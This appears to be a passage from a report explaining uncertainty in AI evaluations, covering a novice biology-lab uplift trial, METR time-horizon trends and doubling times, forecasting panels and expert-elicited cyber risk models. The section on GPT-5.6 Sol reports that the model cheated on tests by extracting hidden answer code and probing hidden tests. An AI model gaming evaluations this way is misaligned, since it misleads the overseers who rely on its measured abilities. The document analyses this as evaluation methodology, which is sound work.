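Experiments like these produce several scores for one AI model. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 hacking tasks in four set-ups and gets 12%, 19%, 31% and 38%. If the evaluator reports this as "between 12% and 38%", the range has none of the properties of a confidence interval, although it looks like one.

A 95% confidence interval depends on random sampling. The evaluator did not choose these four set-ups at random from all those an attacker might use, so the range has no confidence level. Testing another set-up can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, whereas more data usually narrow a confidence interval. The midpoint, 25%, is not a best estimate, because the evaluator could move it by leaving out the weakest set-up.

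The range also does not include the sampling error in each score. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, the 38% at the top of the range has a confidence interval from about 28% to 48%. The best set-up tested could therefore score above 38% on the full pool, and a better set-up that nobody has built could score higher still.

A label for this range should name the conditions at each end and separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For example: "The AI model solved 12% of the tasks with a basic scaffold and 2 million tokens, and 38% with the best scaffold we tried and 50 million tokens. The sampling interval for the second figure is 28% to 48%. The success rate was still rising at the 50 million token limit, so a user with more resources might do better." If the evaluator can report only one figure and the concern is a skilled attacker, the evaluator should report the 38% and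 describe it as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

An exception is when the evaluator samples the conditions. Lior and colleagues draw prompt wordings at random from a defined set, which allows a proper interval for the average over that set. The interval would not apply to wordings outside the set.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these experiments shows what a person could do with the AI model's help. Measuring that help, known as uplift, requires a study with human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the colloquial label for such studies as a primary term because it does not specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. A reader needs to know who had access to the AI model, what they had to do, and what the comparison group used instead.

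In biology, the gap between an AI model's test scores and the real-world help it gives could be wide. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this question so far.

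The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 participants could use only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone received safety training and four hours of training in using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

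Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial started, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three middle tasks as the main outcome. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

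Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed all three. The head counts behind these percentages are easy to recover:

$$0.052 \times 77 \approx 4 \qquad 0.066 \times 76 \approx 5$$

Four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five succeeded without it (6.6%). Reporting these rates to a tenth of a percentage point makes the trial look more precise than it was, because one person in either group accounts for 1.3 points and the whole gap is 1.4. If one more AI user had succeeded, the rates would have been 6.5% and 6.6%. With two more, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported the result as head counts, which are much harder to over-interpret.

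The success rate with AI access was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If AI access made no difference, there would be a 76% chance of at least four of the nine successes falling in the AI group (p = 0.759).

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 people against 31. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would need roughly 250 people in each group. The trial found no significant difference, but summarizing this as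 "no uplift" would be inaccurate.

### The estimate of 1.4 times

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. It uses partial pooling, the method behind HiBayES, and accounts for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task of this kind, the analysis predicts that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

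This does not contradict the main result, because the 0.79 is what happened on three particular tasks taken together, while the 1.42 is a prediction for a hypothetical task. (That both intervals end at 2.62 is a coincidence.) The same analysis estimates the effect on the three core tasks together at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be wrong to compound the 1.42 over three tasks and conclude that AI makes the whole sequence 2.9 times more likely to succeed.

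The pooled analysis uses more of the data, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded, and choosing an analysis that late leaves more room to find a pattern. They checked several other versions and got broadly similar pooled estimates. A fair summary would be "about 1.4 times, but possibly no benefit at all", since the interval is too wide for a second decimal place to be meaningful. An official also needs the starting rate, because 1.4 times 5% is 7% and 1.4 times 50% is 70%.

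Other results also point towards some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 53 of the 77 AI users succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 others, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (51 of 64 against 40 of 64). This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately. If there were no real effect, four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result.

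The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the overall results as a positive trend. That wording is reasonable if readers are also told that the main outcome slightly favored the group without AI.

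### What a larger trial would not settle

The intervals describe chance variation. More of the naturally able novices may have ended up in one group by luck, and some experiments fail for no obvious reason. Recruiting more participants would reduce this uncertainty but not several others.

The trial provides no direct evidence about experts, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, and it does not cover a complete project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks that were in some cases simpler than the real ones. They also had no outside help and could not study at home. These conditions could make the results higher or lower than they would be in a real attempt, and the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 does not account for their effects.

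The participants also had limited skill with AI. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI model to analyse, although the tasks were physical. Hong and colleagues suggest that better training could have produced more uplift, but they also found that participants who used the AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

The AI models have changed the most. The trial began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was added only for the last two weeks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI models had often given incorrect advice. They suggest that novices' lack of practical skill was therefore not the only barrier. AI models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices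 could do now. Only another trial would show how much the better advice helps novices complete laboratory work.

Forecasters may have drawn firmer conclusions from the trial than it supports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Seeing each other's forecasts could have narrowed the range even if respondents learned very little from the trial's nine successes.

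### Uplift on a screen, and a later trial

A second study from early 2026 found a much larger effect, but on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight task sets. Their accuracy with AI models was 4.16 times as high as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

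The AI models were about as old as those in Hong and colleagues' trial, so newer technology does not explain the difference. The most obvious explanation is that answering a question about a laboratory problem requires no manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The studies measured different outcomes, so an average of 1.4 and 4.16 would be meaningless.

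The second study's design was weaker in some respects. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, so those results depend heavily on ten individuals. The other 47 did coding and agent tasks, usually one each, in a single condition. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one task set because a few participants had found some of the test questions online.

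The ratio can also hide how well the novices did. Hindustan Times reports that on one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, above the 22% average for experts without it, while recent AI models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that AI models alone often beat the novices using them. A study of novices may therefore underestimate what a more skilful user could get from the same AI model.

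The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later trial that the developer Reflection ran for its AI model Beam. A small number of novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing AI model. Graders scored the plans against 14 criteria. The Beam group scored lower, and fewer of its plans earned any points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Since the comparison group also had an AI model, the trial addresses whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available. It cannot show how much either model helps a novice who would otherwise have only the internet.

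## Trends and forecasts built on test results

The AI models in Hong and colleagues' trial were out of date within a year, and most test results go out of date about as quickly. Officials therefore want to know how fast AI models are improving and when one will reach a level that matters. Forecasts usually start from the time horizon, the measure AISI used to compare token budgets, which expresses task length as the time a human would need. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its chart of time horizons against release dates is now one of the best known in AI. Forecasting from that chart takes several steps, and the interval around each point covers the uncertainty from only some of them.

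### From task results to a doubling time

METR starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The AI model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and each run passes or fails.

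The next step is to fit a curve. METR (2026) explained the formula in a March analysis of its own assumptions. For a task that takes a human time $t$, the AI model's predicted success rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the runs. The formula gives one half when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$.

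For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, $h$ is about 12 hours, and a $\beta$ of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results. With these values, the curve predicts a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. An official who hears "12 hours" from one adviser and "just over an hour" from another may therefore be hearing about the same model and runs.

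The 12 hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the AI model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success on a particular 12-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

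The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading AI model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For just two AI models, the calculation is

$$D = \frac{\text{time between releases}}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 5.3 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (5.5 doublings in 29 months) and every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 (two doublings in six months). METR fits its trend line to many AI models, so no single pair changes the estimated doubling time this much, but the choice of starting point still affects it.

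### What the interval covers

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. This accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's estimate is held at 3 hours, that interval would imply a doubling time between about six weeks and eight months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

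The upper end is so high because METR has too few hard tasks. None takes a person more than 30 hours, so when an AI model solves most of the long ones, few remain to show where it would start to fail. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The "at least" refers to this measurement limit, but is easy to misread as the bottom of the interval, which is 8.5 hours. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was harder to misread because it gave the range, 75 to 350 minutes, before the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

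The bootstrap repeats the same analysis on redrawn data, so it can't detect a mistake in the analysis. METR found such a mistake in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would matter. For Opus 4.6, the results included:

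| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None (the corrected estimate) | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Make both of the last two changes | 5 h 20 min |

The change to the short tasks lowers the AI model's 50% horizon even though it improves the model's record. METR's formula assigns a near-certain chance of success to very easy tasks. When an AI model fails a few of them, the fitted curve is shallower and stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

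The human task times are uncertain too. METR found that a single person's time was within about a factor of three of a task's true length 80% of the time, and a researcher's estimate was within a factor of four. In its January update, METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. When task lengths are uncertain, the longest ones are likely to be overestimated, which would make the best AI models' horizons too long. METR's correction for this is rough, and METR could not rule out a true reduction in those horizons anywhere from zero to 60%.

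METR points out that most of these alternatives stay inside the published interval, which is a fair defence of the chart. But almost all of them lower the 50% horizon, which looks more like bias than random error. An interval does not show whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

The defence fails for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. Sol cheated more often than any public AI model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to score those runs:

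- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the cheating runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours.

The printed interval around the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold spread. Changing only the scoring rule raises the estimate about 24-fold, to almost seven times the top of that interval. More runs would narrow the interval but would not bring the three estimates closer together, because they differ in what counts as completing a task. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

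The effect on a forecast is large. Suppose a government wants to know when AI models will have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and assumes that horizons double every four months. Starting from 11.3 hours, models would reach that level in about seven months. Starting from the lower end of the interval, they would take a year, and at the upper end they have already reached it. If cheating counts as success, Sol was already past that level by about 11 months of growth at that rate when METR tested it.

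No rule for scoring cheating is right for every purpose. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether the AI model can do the work, since the model can't rely on an answer key where none exists. But this may understate ability, because a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the runs assumes that cheating is unrelated to how hard the model found the task, which seems unlikely. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes is hardest to justify for ordinary software work and easier to justify for cyberattacks, where finding an unintended way in is part of the skill.

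METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, citing other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This is reasonable for a single assessment, but an estimate chosen partly because it fits the trend cannot serve as independent evidence for that trend.

### Why stated doubling times differ

Published doubling times range from about three to eight months, and much of that spread comes from different start dates and measures.

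| Source | What it measures | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 paper | Software, 50% success | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% success | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% success | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, 50% success | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
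| AISI, using METR's data | Software, 80% success | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber, 80% success | Earlier AI models | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, 80% success | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |

The three January figures come from the same set of estimates, and only the start date changes. The simplest explanation for the differences is that growth has sped up, but a later start date also leaves fewer AI models and gives more weight to the newest, which have the widest intervals. The 89-day figure also predates the March correction, but the correction would change it little. Even if the full 20% came off the last AI model's estimate alone, the figure would rise only to about 93 days, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and the series covers about eight doublings.

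The choice of measure also matters. AISI's reading of METR's data from late 2024 onward gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, compared with about three months for a window that starts at the beginning of that year. If growth has been accelerating, the later window should give the shorter doubling time, but AISI's reading also uses the 80% horizon, a somewhat different set of AI models and later data. A doubling time of about four months is therefore a reasonable summary of recent growth, but only to the nearest month or so.

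The doubling time also assumes that each doubling is an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the data determine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship was close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

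This could have made progress look too fast while the best AI models were passing through the flat region, roughly between GPT-4 (a time horizon of 4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes, in December 2024) by Lee's figures. But horizons grew faster after o1, on tasks where progress should have been harder, so the flat region does not explain the recent acceleration.

### The British cyber estimates

AISI's cyber estimates show how quickly a trend can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI wrote in May that it was "too early to tell" whether these models marked a new pace.

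AISI recalculated its February doubling time leaving out each AI model in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single earlier model was responsible for the trend. These figures are not a range for future growth, and they did not indicate that the next two models would be far above the trend line.

AISI's tests were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the low limit, which understates ability, so that results stay comparable over time. Officials can use these figures to judge the direction and rough speed of change, but the horizon does not measure the longest attack an AI model can manage. AISI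 says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. AI models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

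Critics had made a similar point about the original chart. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human testers were a small and unrepresentative group, and that the tasks are unrealistic in ways METR itself lists: a computer scores them, no other agents interfere, and mistakes rarely have consequences. In January, METR (2026) replied to some misreadings with a post in which one of the original paper's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had also covered areas beyond software, such as self-driving, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. This supports the claim of rapid growth more than it supports any particular number of hours.

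Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's benchmark trend to current models gives an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of this gap arises because METR's human testers come to each task without context, and someone who already knew the project could be up to ten times faster. Naam also argues that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than the horizon on METR's benchmark.

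In an update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's formula to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands, gives a 50% horizon that grows from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes. This is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon from the same curves grows much less, from about 13 minutes to 16.

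This calculation is crude, because two points determine each curve exactly and the 80% figures lie far outside both bands. But it suggests how OpenAI and Naam could both be right. AI models may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing some short ones, so progress looks fast at 50% success and slow at 80%. For a government worried about misuse, the better measure depends on the attacker. Someone who can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked may need only 50% success, or less, while someone who gets one chance needs a reliable model.

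### Forecasts and their record

A forecast from a panel contains two kinds of spread. The forecasters disagree with each other, and each of them is also unsure. Suppose half of a panel expects some capability in two years and the other half in ten, and each forecaster's own range has a standard deviation of one year. The variance formula used earlier for test runs splits the panel's total variance into 1, the average within forecasters, and 16, the variance between them:

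$$1 + 16 = 17$$

In a second panel, every member expects the capability in six years, with a variance of 17. Both panels' combined forecasts have an average of six years and a standard deviation of 4.1 years. Almost nobody on the first panel expects the capability in six years, and finding out which camp is right would resolve most of the uncertainty. Members of the second panel share the same central estimate, but each is very unsure of it. A report that shows only the spread of the forecasters' central estimates would make the second panel look certain.

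The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much a forecast's definitions and conditions matter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The three-year gap between those medians does not show how wide each person's own range is. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, so a person who held both median expert views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%.

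Definitions matter just as much. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". This four-year gap comes mainly from the wording of the questions. The institute's definition is especially demanding, so wording must also explain part of the gap between 2032 and 2050, and it would be wrong to present all 18 years as disagreement about the speed of progress.

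Few of these forecasts will resolve soon, but some shorter-term ones already have, and many of those predicted slower progress than occurred. AISI's February trend held for about three months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised her predictions for software agents after one month because she had underestimated their progress, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. The evidence included the jump from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval around the second figure was 5 to 66 hours, so the jump alone was weak grounds for a revision, even if the revision turns out to be right.

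Other forecasts were too fast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Naam reports that in its fast coding forecast, AI models would by late 2026 complete tasks that take people months. A working month is about 170 hours, while he gets about nine hours by extending METR's 80% trend. The project has since updated its forecasts.

The *AI 2027* scenario may have been too cautious about the pace of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. He puts this several months ahead of the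 *AI 2027* timeline. Whether that forecast was too fast or too slow therefore depends on whether it is judged by task lengths or by the pace of research.

A forecaster cited by thezvi had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which looks low against the same assessment but isn't clearly wrong. The top of that range matches the bottom of METR's interval, and METR's figure includes gains that did not come from AI. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can do little to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

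### Scenarios to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international scientific review, gives scenarios for AI progress to 2030 instead of a single forecast, ranging from progress that slows or stalls to progress that speeds up. METR's three doubling times from January show why one might prefer scenarios. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, about 1,780 days before the end of 2030. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach about 3 working years by then. Doubling every 131 days would bring it to about 74 working years, and every 89 days to more than 6,000. All three doubling times come from the same data and assume that the trend doesn't change. A single number for 2030, even with an interval, would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of start date.

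Scenarios also help when experts agree on what is possible but not on how likely it is. The experts can describe each path, and a government can check whether its plans would work in all of them. For example, a plan to retest AI models every six months would work well enough if horizons doubled every eight months, but if they doubled every six weeks, four doublings would occur between tests.

The case against presenting scenarios without probabilities is that officials need some idea of likelihood to decide how much to spend. Given three such scenarios, many readers will treat them as equally likely or take the middle one as the forecast. Either way, the authors influence readers' probabilities by choosing the scenarios, without having to defend any numbers. Nobody can score the scenarios afterwards, because a set that ranges from stalling to acceleration will include whatever happens, whereas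 the forecasters who gave numbers could be shown to be wrong.

A government can get part of the benefit of probabilities by asking only whether a scenario is likely enough to justify preparing for it. In the earlier example, safeguards cost 25 units and the damage, which occurs only in the fast scenario, costs 100, so preparing is worthwhile if that scenario's probability is above 25%. Experts who cannot agree on whether it is 40% or 70% might still agree that it is above 25%, which is all the official needs to know for that decision. If their estimates fall on both sides of 25%, the official at least knows which disagreement affects the decision.

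## Expert judgement and risk models

A success rate or a time horizon describes what an AI model can do. A government planning its defences also needs to know how much harm would follow, which depends on how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and what their victims would lose. There is little data on most of this, so analysts ask experts, and the experts' uncertainty becomes part of the estimate.

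### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

A risk model is a calculation that turns assumptions about attackers and victims into an estimate of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, each for a different attack scenario. The scenarios are phishing by amateurs; data theft and the sale of stolen access by somewhat more skilled criminals; denial-of-service attacks; ransomware against small firms and against large firms; sabotage of small and of large infrastructure facilities; and espionage by the most capable states.

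Each risk model multiplies four risk factors:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage, the annual damage is $50 million. An AI model that raised each of these four numbers by 50% would multiply the annual damage by about five.

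An attacker has to get through a series of steps, such as gaining access and then running malicious code, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If there are ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. Raising each step to 90% increases that to 35%.

Murray and colleagues first used incident data and expert review to estimate the factors for attackers without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities drawn from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers used five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark as capability levels.

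Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. For each factor and level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. One scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

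The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. After fitting a probability distribution to each estimate, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the annual damage. Repeating this thousands of times would produce a smooth curve of possible damages.

### Average years and bad years

Each draw gives the *average* damage per year if one set of assumptions is true, so the curve shows how unsure the experts are about that average. It does not show how much damage varies from one year to the next. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), makes this distinction explicitly.

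Suppose a kind of sabotage succeeds once every ten years on average and costs $1 billion each time, so the average annual damage is $100 million. If every expert knew this exactly, the curve would be a single spike at $100 million. But if the attacks come at random, about 90% of years would have no damage and the rest would cost $1 billion or more.

If half the experts think the sabotage succeeds once in 20 years and the other half think three times, their estimates of average yearly damage are $50 million and $150 million, so the curve has a standard deviation of $50 million. The damage in an actual year has a standard deviation of about $320 million. A government that budgeted for the spread of the curve would be preparing for less than a sixth of the variation in yearly damage.

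A two-level simulation would cover both uncertainty about the assumptions and variation between years. An outer loop would draw the assumptions, and an inner loop would simulate individual years under each set. The companion paper mentions this method but leaves it out for simplicity. It also gives two examples of claims that risk models could support. One is 90% confidence that the *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion. The other is a stated probability that annual damages exceed some amount, and only this claim needs the inner loop.

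The difference matters less for common attacks. If 10,000 phishing attacks of similar cost succeeded in a typical year, independently of each other, chance would change the annual total by only about 1%. However, ransom payments and recovery costs can vary greatly from year to year, and a change that affects all victims at once doesn't average out.

Experts also find it hard to account for extreme losses when they estimate average damage, and a few catastrophic attacks may make up much of that average. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total risk for this reason, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

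### Wider curves at higher capability

Murray and colleagues compare three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best AI models of October 2025, and an AI model that solves every task in both benchmarks. For nearly all nine scenarios, the curve gets wider and flatter as capability rises. Some of this is arithmetic, since multiplying every estimate by ten also multiplies the spread in dollars by ten. But in the small-firm ransomware scenario, the human experts' curves also had heavier tails at higher capability after the researchers adjusted for scale. This is expected, because nobody had yet observed an AI model at the highest level. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

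The simulated experts' curves did not show the same pattern, as they were narrowest at the October 2025 level and had no clear trend. In the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, those curves are too low and too narrow.

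A narrow range can also distort the central estimate. For quantities, the fitted distribution has the mean

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its lowest and highest values and $m$ is the most likely one. If the most likely damage is $2 million and the range runs from $1 million to $21 million, the mean is $5 million. Narrowing the range to between $1 million and $3 million reduces the mean to $2 million, although the best guess is the same.

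In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the AI models of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the original estimates without AI, so some of the apparent reduction comes from how they expressed their uncertainty.

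The curves also leave out several uncertainties. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), yet phishing showed the largest increase in risk at the October 2025 level. The calculation assumes that attackers can get around all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Even that seems optimistic for the eight simulated scenarios, because the method can get the direction of an effect wrong. The best argument for publishing the numbers is that other experts can see which ones they disagree with, and later data can show that a prediction was wrong.

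### Whether probability suits ignorance

Some researchers doubt that more careful estimates would solve the problem. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that assigning probabilities requires a list of everything that could happen, and that nobody can write a complete list for the most advanced AI. The SaferAI team's choice of scenarios illustrates this concern because it favoured attacks that were already common.

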